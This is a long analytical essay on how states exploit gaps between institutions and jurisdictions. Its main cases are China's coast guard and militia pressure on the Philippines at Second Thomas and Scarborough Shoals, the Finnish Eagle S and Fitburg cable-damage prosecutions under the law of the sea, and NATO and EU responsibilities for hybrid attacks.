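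The Japanese sent carriers with very few aircraft to lure Halsey north, while battleships under Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita approached through the San Bernardino Strait. Halsey chased the carriers with his whole force. Kinkaid had picked up Halsey's message about a plan to form a separate battleship group, and he assumed that this group was guarding the strait, but nobody was. Before dawn on 25 October he asked Halsey whether it was, but the question took more than two hours to arrive, and by then Kurita was about to open fire on a group of small escort carriers.

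Kurita's ships sank one of the carriers and three of their escorts. He then turned back, partly because he thought he had met Halsey's large carriers, a mistake he would have been less likely to make if he had planned to slip between the two fleets. The decoy relied on Halsey's eagerness to sink carriers and might also have drawn away a single fleet under one admiral, though that admiral could hardly have believed that someone else was watching the strait.

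El Alamein, in Egypt, is a clearer example of an attacker deliberately targeting a boundary. In late October 1942 the British commander, Bernard Montgomery, learned that German troops had moved towards the coast. He shifted his final attack south, to where the German and Italian positions met, so that it would fall mainly on the Italians. The attack began on 2 November, and within three days the German and Italian army was in retreat.

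Even so, it is hard to tell whether the attackers were targeting the boundary between the two armies or the weaker army. The Italians had worse tanks and anti-tank guns than the Germans and would have been an attractive target anywhere on the front. Later that month, Soviet forces surrounded the Germans at Stalingrad largely by breaking through the Romanian armies on either side of them. The Soviets attacked long stretches of the Romanian front, which suggests that the Romanians' poor equipment mattered more to them than exactly where the Romanian sector ended. The same could be said of the South Koreans in 1950.

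### The lines between American regional commands

The US military now divides the world among regional commands. European Command covers Russia, Central Command covers most of the Middle East, and Indo-Pacific Command covers China. Each commander reports to the Secretary of Defense, so when a crisis crosses a boundary between commands, the commanders involved have no common superior below the Secretary. Senior American officers have argued that rivals exploit these boundaries. General Joseph Dunford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2015 to 2019, warned that a conflict with a major power would spread across several regions at once, but that the military still planned and commanded wars largely region by region.

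In December 2016 Congress gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a formal role in advising the Secretary of Defense on how operations in different regions fit together and when to move forces from one command to another. The Pentagon came to call this role "global integrator". The chairman doesn't command any of those forces, and the Secretary still has to decide. The chairman may speed up a decision by preparing it in advance, but the boundaries between commands remain the same.

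There is little evidence that rivals choose where to act because of the boundaries between commands. When Russia sent forces to Syria, in Central Command's area, in 2015, it was already fighting in Ukraine, in European Command's area. But it also had an ally and a naval base in Syria, and would have had both even if a single American general had been responsible for the two countries. Better evidence would be a rival's planning document, or incidents that moved when the Pentagon redrew the boundaries. The Pentagon transferred Israel from European to Central Command in 2021, but the region has seen so much upheaval since then that any effect would be hard to isolate. The case for a global integrator is stronger if it rests on the delays that the boundaries cause, since those would be harmful whether or not an enemy had planned on them.

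## Coast guards and fishing militia in the South China Sea

China claims almost all of the South China Sea, including reefs and fishing grounds inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. It enforces the claim mostly with fishing boats and coast guard ships, which can block and ram other vessels and injure people without obviously starting a war. They operate just below the threshold at which the armed forces, rather than the police, would have to respond. A similar threshold determines when the United States has to help the Philippines under their defence treaty.

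Chinese coast guard ships carry the service's name on their hulls, so it is clear who is responsible. Diaz's *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* leaves them out of its guide to gray zone crises because China does not hide its role. In the choice model, detection is nearly certain, and China benefits from doubt about which institution should respond and what that institution may do.

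### Militia, coast guard and navy

The first of China's three layers of force at sea is the *maritime militia*, fishing boats and crews that the military can call on. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a research programme in Washington, describes two militia fleets in *Wherever They May Roam*. Professional crews sail purpose-built vessels from the island province of Hainan, while the larger "Spratly Backbone Fleet" consists of commercial boats whose owners receive subsidies for operating in disputed waters. Militia units answer to both the local military command and the local government.

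The second layer is the coast guard, which the central government funds. In 2018 China moved it from a civilian agency into the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Commission also commands the navy, the third layer, whose warships have usually waited farther away.

Chinese law counts the regular military, the armed police and the militia all as armed forces. The Philippines keeps its armed forces separate from law enforcement. Its navy answers to the defence department and its coast guard to the transport department, while a fisheries bureau under the agriculture department carries fuel to fishermen. China can therefore switch from using trawlers to using warships within one chain of command, while the Philippines has to hand the problem from one department to another.

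AMTI counted a daily average of 241 militia vessels in 2025, up from 232 in 2024 and its highest figure yet. Most of these boats don't show up reliably on the system ships use to broadcast their positions. AMTI's *All Together Now* explains that researchers counted vessels 45 to 65 metres long in satellite images of 12 reefs, about four times a month, and estimated the numbers for the days in between. The method misses smaller militia boats and any away from those reefs.

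### The opponent's dilemma

Suppose thirty Chinese trawlers anchor at a reef in the Philippine EEZ and Filipino fishermen can no longer get in. If Manila sends a warship, the ship's guns threaten what look like civilian boats. China can then send its own warships and say the Philippines brought in the military first. The United States may also hesitate to treat whatever follows as an attack on its ally.

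If Manila sends a coast guard ship instead, China can respond with more and larger ships. China's largest coast guard ship is about 165 metres long, while the largest Philippine ones are about 97 metres. If Manila sends nothing, the trawlers stay, and their presence gradually becomes normal.

Something similar happened in 2012 at Scarborough Shoal, a ring-shaped reef about 124 nautical miles (230 kilometres) off the main Philippine island of Luzon. In April the Philippine Navy sent its largest warship to inspect Chinese fishing boats there, and a boarding party found giant clams and live sharks. Two Chinese civilian patrol ships then moved between the warship and the boats, which prevented any arrests. The Philippines soon replaced the warship with a coast guard vessel, but the Chinese presence grew. The Philippine ships left in June, and China has controlled the shoal ever since. This was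 six years before the Chinese coast guard's transfer, so the method did not depend on a single chain of command.

### What counts as an armed attack

Under Article IV of the 1951 US–Philippines Mutual Defense Treaty, each country recognises that an armed attack on either of them in the Pacific would endanger its own peace and safety. Each declares that it "would act to meet the common dangers in accordance with its constitutional processes". They must report the attack and their response to the UN Security Council, and end that response once the Council has taken the steps needed to restore peace. Under Article V, the promise covers attacks on either country's home territory, on islands under its jurisdiction in the Pacific, and "on its armed forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific".

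American officials have since specified which ships the treaty covers and where. In July 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken named armed forces, public vessels and aircraft in the South China Sea, according to Asian Journal's *US warns China about attacking PH* (2021). A coast guard ship is arguably a public vessel, but the two governments removed the doubt in May 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S.-Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines* (2023) includes both coast guards, "anywhere in the South China Sea". The State Department repeated this in October 2025, after Chinese ships rammed a Philippine fisheries vessel and fired water cannon at it.

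None of this settles how violent an act has to be to count as an "armed attack". RANE's *Clarified U.S. Defense Commitments Rock the Boat in the South China Sea* (2023) noted that a joint statement issued the same week also left the threshold unclear. There is a case for leaving it unclear, because China would know how far it could safely go if the threshold were published. But the ambiguity also leaves Manila unsure of American help.

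On 31 May 2024, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. told a defence conference in Singapore that a wilful act that killed a Filipino citizen would come very close to an act of war. This threshold was only partial, because it did not cover the wide range of violence short of death.

### Second Thomas Shoal, 17 June 2024

Chinese forces entered that range seventeen days later. In 1999 the Philippines deliberately ran an old warship, the BRP *Sierra Madre*, aground on Second Thomas Shoal. A small garrison of marines and sailors lives aboard, and China regularly obstructs the boats that supply it.

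On 17 June two navy boats with inflatable hulls reached the *Sierra Madre* with supplies. Seaman Jeffrey Facundo, aboard one of them, later told a Philippine Senate inquiry that Chinese coast guard personnel arrived soon afterwards. He said that around eight Chinese vessels approached and "rammed our boat straight away", without warning (Bloomberg, 2024). The vessels pinned the two boats against the *Sierra Madre*'s hull and surrounded them.

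Facundo lost his right thumb in the ramming. *New details on CCG's actions in Ayungin* (2024) describes body-camera footage of a Chinese boat ramming one of the Philippine boats while a crew member makes a tourniquet. The Chinese also used tear gas, rocks and blinding strobe lights during the fight. The Maritime Executive's *Video Shows China Coast Guard Ramming and Threatening Philippine Soldiers* describes phone footage in which the Chinese appear to threaten the crews with axes and knives, remove the cargo and tow the boats away. They also took the Filipinos' rifles, but nobody fired a gun.

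Castro (2024) reported that the Philippine military chief, General Romeo Brawner, called the event "piracy" and demanded the weapons back. In international law, piracy is a crime that people on private ships commit for private ends. By using the term, Brawner treated the event as a police matter rather than a military one, even though the term did not fit a government service.

Philippine officials at first disagreed about what had happened. Marcos's executive secretary said that it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident, and the defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, contradicted him within days. Marcos then said that the Chinese had acted deliberately but that it was not an armed attack, since nobody had fired or pointed a gun. The treaty does not mention guns, and axes are also weapons. His decision was political, and he had good reason to be careful. Invoking the treaty would have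 forced the United States either to confront China over a clash in which someone lost a thumb or to refuse publicly. AMTI's *Shifting Tactics at Second Thomas Shoal* judges that the clash came closer than any earlier one to triggering the treaty.

Washington restated its commitment, and in July China and the Philippines reached a provisional agreement on supply missions, though they soon disagreed publicly about its terms. A mission on 27 July passed without incident. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 24, 2026* (2026) argues that China eases off when violence might draw in the United States, and gives the June clash as its example. One case can't establish a rule, but it is better evidence that China targets seams between institutions than the mere use of a coast guard, because many states use coast guards to patrol waters they claim.

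Some of the pressure appears to have moved elsewhere. On 10 August 2024 Chinese jets dropped flares in front of a Philippine aircraft near Scarborough Shoal, and on 19 August coast guard ships from the two countries collided near Sabina Shoal. However, China had a separate reason to act at Sabina, because the Philippines had kept a coast guard ship there since April.

### Scarborough Shoal and the clashes of 2026

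By 2025 Scarborough Shoal had become the coast guard's main concern. *AMTI*, a Maritime Executive article on the programme's ship-tracking data, reports that Chinese coast guard ships were there on at least 352 days that year. The combined number of days these ships spent there more than doubled from 2024. In September China approved a nature reserve at the shoal, which gives its coast guard another set of rules to enforce.

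On 11 August 2025 a Chinese coast guard ship and a Chinese navy destroyer collided near Scarborough Shoal while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel. The collision crushed the coast guard ship's bow. Manila blamed dangerous Chinese manoeuvres. Both ships ultimately answered to the Central Military Commission, but this evidently did not ensure that their captains could work together at high speed.

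The destroyer's part in the chase also suggests that the navy is moving closer. In March 2026 the Philippines complained that a Chinese warship had pointed its fire-control radar, which aims weapons, at a Philippine vessel, according to a timeline in *Rift deepens between the Philippines, China over South China Sea* (The Straits Times, 2026). In June the two navies faced each other near Scarborough, which *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) described as rare.

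Violence broke out again at Second Thomas Shoal on 20 July. A small Chinese coast guard boat approached the *Sierra Madre* to take photographs, and two Philippine boats went out to meet it. Videos from both sides show the boats colliding and the crews hitting each other with oars and batons. A Filipino sailor suffered a head wound. The United States condemned China's conduct, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an American coast guard vessel had helped to rescue the injured man (Chi, 2026, *Rubio cites US Coast Guard role after Ayungin baton attack*).

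On 23 and 24 July Chinese ships fired water cannon at Philippine government vessels at Scarborough Shoal. In September Manila accused China of ramming a boat on a refuelling mission and, a week later, of obstructing a supply run to Second Thomas Shoal. In October China's ambassador said his country could easily win by force but chose peace. UDN's *南海持續緊張之際 美國重申對菲律賓安全承諾* (2026) reports that Teodoro called this intimidation and said invoking the treaty remained possible.

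### China's legal account

China describes all of this as policing its own territory. After the June 2024 clash, it said its coast guard had taken "necessary measures", such as interception and boarding inspections, to protect its sovereignty, and had been "professional and restrained", according to DW. *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal* (Dang, 2026) sets out China's similar account of the July 2026 fight. China said the Philippine side illegally launched boats from the *Sierra Madre*, whose crews ignored warnings and rammed a Chinese patrol. It also said the Filipinos struck first and the Chinese officers took "reciprocal countermeasures" in accordance with the law.

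Zheng Zhihua, a scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has argued that any country would use water cannon if foreigners had occupied its land for 27 years, according to Head Topics' *Phil Coast Guard Rejects Chinese Scholar Claims on Second Thomas Shoal*. Much of his argument would hold if Second Thomas Shoal were Chinese, because a state may police its own territory, though China would still have to justify the force it used.

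An international tribunal rejected the basis for that claim in 2016. It placed Second Thomas Shoal within the Philippines' EEZ and continental shelf, and found that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough. It did not decide who owns Scarborough. China took no part in the case and regards the ruling as void.

The tribunal also declined to rule on the stand-off around the *Sierra Madre*, because the judges considered it plainly military and China had used its right under the law of the sea to exclude disputes about military activities. China thus benefits from both descriptions of its actions. Calling them policing makes a military response look excessive, and the judges' view that the stand-off was military kept that dispute out of court.

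### Whether the Philippine reply works

In early 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard began to publicise Chinese actions, releasing videos and taking journalists on its missions. This has done a lot to expose the militia, but the number of boats still went up. AMTI thinks the Spratly Backbone boats are less useful to China now that other governments know they are not ordinary fishing boats, and its *Dropping the Act* suggests that officials have stopped pressing owners to keep up the pretence.

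Publicity has not stopped the violence. AMTI identified ten occasions between 2021 and June 2024 on which Chinese ships used force against supply missions to Second Thomas Shoal, seven of them in the last nine months of that period. It counted only reported incidents, so the publicity campaign may have raised the count, but the injuries also became worse. On 24 July 2026, Chinese ships fired water cannon at a vessel with a CNN crew on board.

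Some evidence suggests that China does change its behaviour when other governments are watching. The Philippine military saw 19 Chinese vessels in the waters it monitors between 9 and 16 November 2026, when the country hosted a summit of Southeast Asian leaders, and 48 the following week. In a radio interview quoted in the Daily Tribune's *Chinese vessels in WPS surge to 48 after ASEAN Summit* (2026), a military spokesman said he could only guess that China had held ships back because of the summit. Two weeks of data are weak evidence, though, and the July clashes happened while the region's foreign ministers were meeting in Manila.

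Keeping civilian ships in front has worked better for the Philippines at Second Thomas than at Scarborough. The ten incidents AMTI recorded affected about a quarter of the supply missions it identified, and Chinese ships stopped supplies from getting through only twice, in November 2021 and June 2024. At Scarborough, Philippine ships handed out fuel to 40 to 50 fishing boats on 27 October 2026 without interference, but Chinese coast guard and navy vessels were in the approaches (*Chinese ships seen near PH fuel distribution to fishermen at Scarborough Shoal*, 2026), and China still controls the shoal. The garrison at Second Thomas probably accounts for much of the difference. China would find it hard to present an attack on the *Sierra Madre*, a Philippine warship with a crew aboard, as policing, so it puts pressure on the supply boats instead.

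The Philippines also sails and trains with the American, Japanese and Indian navies. These patrols may deter a serious attack, but they did not prevent China's build-up at Scarborough in 2025. Joint patrols with the US Coast Guard, which a senior Pentagon official announced in 2026, suit the problem better because American crews could help a Philippine ship without anyone first deciding whether an armed attack had taken place. Heydarian, in *Elbridge Colby's S. China Sea Reassurance Deepens Manila's Trilemma*, doubts that Washington will provide enough help. More American ships could also make the dispute harder to calm.

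## Damage to Baltic Sea cables and the limits of jurisdiction at sea

In the Baltic, the difficulty comes after a ship has been caught, whereas at the reefs of the South China Sea, the Philippines has to choose which of several services to send, any of which it could lawfully use. Finland has twice seized a ship that had just broken undersea cables, and both times the accused seamen argued that no Finnish court could try them. If they were right, the countries that suffer the damage can't punish it when it happens in the sea between Finland and Estonia, and the power to do so belongs to a small Pacific or Caribbean state that registers ships for a fee and has no cables there.

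Five incidents since 2022 have drawn the most attention.

| Date | Damage | Ship and flag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Explosions wreck the Nord Stream gas pipelines | A chartered yacht, according to German investigators | Germany pursues Ukrainian suspects |
| October 2023 | Balticconnector gas pipeline and telecommunications cables | *Newnew Polar Bear*, Hong Kong | Hong Kong charges the captain in 2025 |
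| November 2024 | Two telecommunications cables | *Yi Peng 3*, China | Swedish investigators can't establish whether it was deliberate |
| 25 December 2024 | One power cable and four telecommunications cables | *Eagle S*, Cook Islands | Case dismissed in 2025, revived in 2026 |
| 31 December 2025 | Two telecommunications cables | *Fitburg*, St Vincent and the Grenadines | Two convictions in November 2026, open to appeal |

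Only the Nord Stream explosions were undoubtedly deliberate, and suspicion there has fallen on Ukrainians, not Russia. The Chinese ship *Yi Peng 3* is the clearest example of the gap in jurisdiction. It anchored between Denmark and Sweden for about a month, outside both countries' territorial waters, and neither could search it without China's consent. Chinese investigators eventually boarded with Swedish police as observers, but China did not let the Swedish prosecutor join them, and the ship then left.

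### The *Eagle S* on Christmas Day 2024

The *Eagle S* was sailing from the Russian port of Ust-Luga to the Mediterranean when its port-side anchor, which weighed more than ten tonnes, fell to the seabed. The ship lost speed but kept going. According to the prosecutors' timetable in *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), the anchor broke the EstLink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia at 12.26 pm. At 3.20 pm Finnish officials radioed to ask where the ship's anchors were, and two officers replied that both were up and secured. Between 6.04 and 6.44 pm the anchor broke four telecommunications cables. A few minutes later the crew hauled in the chain on Finnish orders, and the anchor came off.

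The officers denied any crime. The first officer said he had answered in good faith, because nobody had lowered an anchor since the ship left port. He and the second officer said they had heard that mechanical trouble had slowed the ship, and both thought the weather might have contributed.

Prosecutors argued that the officers had knowingly neglected their duties on a ship in terrible condition. The brake on the anchor windlass was worn out, a corroded pin held part of the chain stopper in place, and someone had attached the backup cable to the wrong piece of equipment. In the prosecutors' view, the officers must have thought it at least likely that the anchor would fall and damage something, and had then ignored clear signs that it had. Prosecutors did not claim that the crew had intended to cut cables or had acted on anyone's orders.

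### Which state may try a foreign crew

Finland's claim to try the officers relies on the *territorial principle*, under which a state may punish crimes committed on its territory. Finnish law treats a crime as committed both where the offender acted and where the harm named in the offence's definition occurred. If a man standing in one country shoots someone across the border, both countries can try him. By the same reasoning, officers who drag an anchor through the exclusive economic zone (EEZ) may commit a crime in Finland if a Finnish company loses its cable.

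The officers relied on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 58(2) applies most high-seas rules in the EEZ, as long as they don't conflict with the EEZ's own rules. Under one of these, Article 97(1), only the flag state or the accused person's own country may bring criminal proceedings against a ship's crew after a collision or "any other incident of navigation". For the *Eagle S* officers, that meant the Cook Islands, Georgia or India.

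This rule goes back to a 1926 collision between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship. Turkey tried a French officer, and the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that it was entitled to do so. Shipping nations did not want their officers tried abroad for mistakes on the open sea, and later treaties reversed the result.

Article 113 requires each state to make it an offence for its own ships, and for people under its jurisdiction, to break a cable wilfully or through culpable negligence. It does not require states to enforce that law. Finland's version carries only a fine unless another law provides a heavier penalty, according to the CML CMI Database, which summarises maritime judgments.

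### Two readings of Article 97

The Helsinki District Court first considered whether the harm had occurred in Finland. The main charge, aggravated criminal mischief, requires a particularly serious danger to energy supply or something equally important, and the judges did not find one. The loss of EstLink 2 could at worst have led to power cuts of a few hours, and only if other equipment had failed at the same time in cold, windless weather. The cable had been carrying electricity from Finland to Estonia, and according to one official opinion, Finnish electricity prices fell slightly after it broke. But the charges of aggravated criminal damage and interference with communications could rest on financial loss, which Finnish companies had certainly suffered, so for those charges the judges accepted that the alleged offence had taken place in Finland.

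The Helsinki judges then considered whether Article 97 of the convention took that jurisdiction away. In a 2020 arbitration over the *Enrica Lexie*, an Italian tanker from which marines had shot two Indian fishermen, the tribunal held that an incident of navigation must relate to a ship's movement or manoeuvring. The judges thought that an anchor falling off a moving ship met this test. They also cited a 1956 commentary by the UN's International Law Commission that gives cable damage as an example of such an incident. Prosecutors argued that Article 97 could not cover intentional crimes, but the judges found no such exception in its wording. On 3 October 2025 they dismissed the case and ordered the Finnish state to pay the officers' legal costs, totalling about €193,000.

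The judges noted that some lawyers doubt whether Article 97 protects a crew that drags an anchor to break cables, but nobody had alleged that here. On this reading, prosecutors might have a case against a crew accused of deliberate sabotage, the hardest charge to prove, but not against one accused of letting a wrecked ship plough up the seabed.

On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned the decision. It agreed that the effects placed the alleged crime in Finland, and added that the Cook Islands could also try it. The two courts disagreed mainly about the word "incident". According to the CML CMI Database, the appeal judges thought the word implied an event comparable to a collision, with consequences that nobody intended. The fall of the anchor and the damage it first caused could qualify. But the officers had then given false information and sailed on for more than three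 hours without slowing or checking the anchor. If they had stopped and looked, at least the last four cables would have survived. The judges concluded that this was no longer an incident of navigation.

The judges considered Article 113 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea irrelevant, since a duty to make something a crime doesn't determine which court may hear the case. That left both Finland and the Cook Islands with jurisdiction. Article 59 calls for a fair solution when states' interests in the exclusive economic zone conflict, and the judges chose Finland because of the extent of the harm there.

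The appeal court's reasoning fits the history of Article 97 better than the District Court's does. The rule protects officers from foreign trials over mistakes at sea, and misleading the coast guard about an anchor is a different kind of act. The reasoning is weaker for EstLink 2, which had broken almost three hours before the radio call. The judges sent the whole case back for trial, but if only the later conduct took it outside Article 97, the officers can still argue that the first break was an incident of navigation. That break matters more financially, because the owners of EstLink 2 want about €105 million in compensation, while the telecommunications company Elisa asked for less than €300,000.

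LB.ua reports that the shipping company has joined the officers' request for leave to appeal, and that the Supreme Court had not ruled on it by 27 October 2026. Even if Finland wins, it may have nobody to put on trial. Інше ТВ's *Раптово. Справа танкеру Eagle S, який пошкодив силові кабелі у Балтійському морі* (2026) reports that Deputy Prosecutor General Jukka Rappe could not say when a new trial might take place, because the officers were abroad.

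### The *Fitburg* convictions

The *Fitburg*, a cargo ship carrying Russian steel, left St Petersburg for Haifa, Israel, on 30 December 2025. The next day it dragged its anchor chain, with the anchor's shank attached, along about 130 kilometres of seabed. PortNews reports that the ship crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two telecommunications cables belonging to Elisa and Arelion. Finnish authorities intercepted the ship and escorted it to a port west of Helsinki.

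This time the accused were still in Finland when the Helsinki District Court gave its verdict on 5 November 2026. It sentenced the captain, Andrei Maksimenko, to three years and six months in prison, and the boatswain, Vusal Majidov, to two years and ten months. A boatswain looks after a ship's deck equipment, including its anchors. RMF24's *Przez 130 km ciągnęli kotwicę po dnie Bałtyku. Uszkodzone kable i wyrok* reports that the sentences were heavier than prosecutors had sought. The men must also pay about €1.9 million between them, and the captain another €85,000. They were the first people convicted in Finland over this series of cable breaks. The captain intends to appeal.

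The findings about the anchor differ sharply from those in the *Eagle S* case. The judges found that the anchor was raised when the ship left St Petersburg, that its lock worked, and that someone lowered it before the ship left Russian territorial waters. Investigators had found drag marks running towards the Russian maritime boundary, Helsinki Times reports. According to Mediafax's *Un căpitan rus, condamnat la închisoare*, the defence suggested that a technical fault might have dropped the anchor without the crew's knowledge. The judges rejected this, finding that both men must have known the anchor was dragging and that Majidov had helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after Finnish authorities first made contact.

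A Finnish court can convict someone of *törkeä tuhotyö* without finding that he worked for a foreign state. English-language reports call the offence "aggravated sabotage", which sounds like the work of an enemy agent, but the English translation of the *Eagle S* judgment uses "aggravated criminal mischief". Prosecutors did not claim that Maksimenko had ordered the anchor lowered or that Majidov had helped to lower it.

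The court convicted the *Fitburg* men of this offence, although it had found too little danger for it in the *Eagle S* case, where the damage was worse. One difference is how the judges treated cables that did not break. In 2025 they considered it irrelevant that the *Eagle S* would very likely have hit more cables if nobody had stopped it. The *Fitburg* had already dragged its anchor across seven other cables and a gas pipeline, and the judges attributed the limited damage to chance.

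The court held that Finland could try intentional offences committed outside its territorial waters if they had consequences in Finland. The two cables broke in Estonia's exclusive economic zone, according to RMF24, so Finland punished foreigners on a Caribbean-flagged ship for damage in another country's zone. In Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026), Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law at the University of Helsinki, called the legal question very difficult and pointed out that national courts have rarely had the chance to consider such cases.

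### Accident or sabotage

If all the anchor cases were accidents, they show what the gap allows but not whether anyone tries to exploit it. There is substantial evidence that they were. Worldwide, 150 to 200 undersea cable faults occur in a typical year, mostly from fishing and anchoring. In January 2025 another ship, the *Vezhen*, broke a cable between Latvia and Sweden, and Swedish prosecutors concluded within days that it was an accident caused by bad weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship. Martin's report of officials' growing confidence also supports this explanation.

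In the *Eagle S* case, the finding that the anchor's fastenings failed supports the view that the damage was accidental. Widespread rust and wear on an old tanker point to neglect, although someone could weaken a fastening on purpose. The false answer to the coast guard looks more suspicious, but officers who had lost an anchor through carelessness would also have had reason to lie, or they might have answered without looking. The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025) mentions trial evidence that the ship's voyage data recorder was not working. There were also allegations that the ship's manager had told the captain to destroy messages. A company facing a claim of €100 million might give that order after an accident too.

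The *Fitburg* evidence is harder to explain as an accident. The global figures for cable faults are less helpful here because they include every trawl net that snags a cable and every ship that anchors in the wrong place. Few of those ships towed an anchor for 130 kilometres with a working anchor lock and a crew that knew what was happening. Martin also reported the officials' view before the trial, although some officials may already have known the evidence.

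Still, the court's findings leave out who lowered the anchor and why, which are the most important facts. A crew might lower an anchor for an ordinary reason, fail to raise it properly, and then carry on because stopping would take time and money. That would be reckless and, in the court's view, criminal, but it would not be a Russian operation. When the trial opened, the two men said they had believed the anchor was secure, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain and Boatswain Go on Trial in Finland for Anchor Dragging Incident*.

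Russia's conduct elsewhere makes a Russian order more plausible but is not evidence that one was given on either ship. The Associated Press has counted around 200 acts of sabotage and other hostile activity across Europe since 2022 that Western officials blame on Russia, according to Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026). Russia denies any part in cutting cables, Infomarine reports. No court has found that it ordered either act, and its possible responsibility was not discussed at the *Eagle S* trial, according to The Moscow Times' *Finland Dismisses Case Over Baltic Cable Cuts* (2025).

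The *Eagle S* incident was therefore probably an accident that the crew made much worse. The *Fitburg* crew acted deliberately, if the verdict stands, but their purpose is unknown. Even an order from Moscow would not prove that anyone chose the EEZ because jurisdiction there is limited, since the main shipping route from St Petersburg runs through it.

### What the rulings leave open

If the Supreme Court leaves the appeal ruling in place, Finland will be able to try crews that knowingly keep dragging an anchor, even if their flag state objects. In the choice model, this raises *a*, the chance that an institution that takes the case has the power to act. Early detection now also has legal value, because the Court of Appeal relied heavily on what the *Eagle S* officers did during and after the radio call. A coast guard that calls sooner can show sooner that a crew was on notice.

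A crew that breaks one cable, answers truthfully and stops would still have a good claim to the protection of Article 97. That protection is appropriate after a real accident, but a saboteur could behave the same way, and breaking a single cable can do serious harm. EstLink 2 was out of service for about six months. In such a case, prosecutors would have to prove that the crew meant to do the damage without the hours of dragging and false answers that helped them in the two Finnish cases.

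The rulings also don't give anyone a new power to board ships in the EEZ. A state can do little with the power to try a crew if it can't arrest them, and Finland made both seizures by getting the ships into its own waters. The Helsinki District Court thought it made no difference to jurisdiction whether the *Eagle S* had entered those waters voluntarily. If a captain refuses to come in, Finland could still have no one to try, however strong its case. The *Yi Peng 3*, for example, stayed out. Bringing a ship in can also limit what a state can do next. LB.ua reports that Finnish customs found that the *Fitburg*'s steel was under sanctions but opened no criminal investigation, because the ship had entered Finnish waters only on the authorities' orders.

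Flag states that never prosecute remain a problem wherever Article 97 applies. Flag states sometimes do act, as Hong Kong did over the Balticconnector, but its charges came about nineteen months after the damage. Where Article 97 does not apply, the Court of Appeal's approach means that Finland no longer has to wait for the flag state. It also replaces part of the jurisdictional gap with an overlap, because a break may affect the countries at both ends of a cable, and both could prosecute alongside the flag state. Finnish and Estonian investigators worked together on the *Fitburg*, and Finland took the case, but countries on worse terms might each leave an expensive trial to the other.

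Finland and Estonia could also reduce the gap by extending their territorial seas to meet in the middle of the Gulf of Finland. The gulf is narrow enough, but in the 1990s the two countries agreed to leave a corridor of EEZ between them so that ships could pass freely. Under Article 27 of the convention, a coastal state may arrest people on a foreign ship passing through its territorial sea if the consequences of their crime extend to that state. Closing the corridor would therefore help with some future cases, but it would give up part of the freedom of navigation that both countries chose to protect, and it would not help with cables elsewhere in the Baltic.

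Finally, prosecution mostly threatens the crew. Even if a ship's owner lets it decay, or a government pays someone to drop an anchor, the captain is the one who goes to prison. The risk of being jailed by a Finnish court may make seamen more careful and harder to recruit for sabotage, but it does much less to deter a government that considers them expendable.

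## How NATO and the EU divide responsibility for hybrid attacks

Finland tried the *Eagle S* officers on its own, but NATO and the European Union, both of which it belongs to, have also taken on the protection of cables. In January 2025 NATO began Baltic Sentry, a patrol of warships, aircraft and naval drones in the Baltic Sea. In February the EU published a cable security plan, in which it promised money for new cables, better monitoring and repair ships. The two efforts complement each other fairly well because NATO's members have navies and the EU has a budget and can make laws. Neither effort created new powers to board foreign ships in the exclusive economic zone.

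Responsibility for other hostile acts is less clear. NATO has 32 members and the EU has 27, and 23 countries belong to both. If a drone carrying explosives turns up at an airport in one of those 23 countries, responsibilities overlap. The local police, the national army, NATO and the EU could all respond, and each has some reason to leave it to the others.

### What NATO and the EU can each do

Both organisations leave the first response to the country under attack. NATO's *Countering hybrid threats* states this outright, and the EU's treaty makes national security the responsibility of each member state. This arrangement helps only if the attacked country can act, so a lot depends on what help it can get.

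Article 4 of NATO's treaty lets any member call for consultations if it believes a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, though each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary". NATO has said since 2016 that a hybrid attack could also lead to Article 5. *NATO's Strategic Adaptation to Hybrid Threats* (2019), a summary from JALLC, the alliance's lessons-learned centre, says NATO's governing Council "could decide to invoke" the article, wording that commits nobody in advance. As with the US–Philippines treaty, the vagueness may be useful. *Collective Defence in the Age of Hybrid Warfare*, from the Institute of International Relations Prague, argues that Russia could more easily stay just below a clearer threshold.

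The EU's mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, is stronger on paper. If a member suffers armed aggression on its territory, the others owe it help "by all the means in their power". But CursDeGuvernare's *UE va pregăti un plan detaliat pentru ”Pactul de asistență reciprocă* points out that the clause has no detailed operational plans or military structures to support it. Newsbeast (2026) describes a paper in which the EU's diplomatic service admitted that member states had no common understanding of how to invoke or apply the clause. The treaty sets out no procedure and gives the EU's institutions no role, so the attacked country decides whether to use the clause and what to ask for.

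A separate solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers terrorist attacks and disasters. In 2019 the member governments accepted that it could also apply to a severe crisis caused by hybrid activity, according to OSW's *The resilience of the European Union and NATO* (2025).

| Tool | Trigger | Who decides | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Article 4 | A member sees a threat to its own or an ally's security | Any member can demand talks | Several times, including by Poland in September 2025 |
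| NATO Article 5 | Armed attack, and possibly a hybrid one | All 32 members must agree | Once, after 11 September 2001 |
| EU Article 42(7) | Armed aggression on a member's territory | The attacked country invokes it | Once, by France in November 2015 |
| EU Article 222 | Terrorist attack or disaster, and possibly a hybrid crisis | The affected country asks, and the Council of the EU coordinates | None known |
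| EU sanctions | Hostile conduct by particular people or organisations | All 27 members must agree | Against people and bodies involved in Russian destabilisation |

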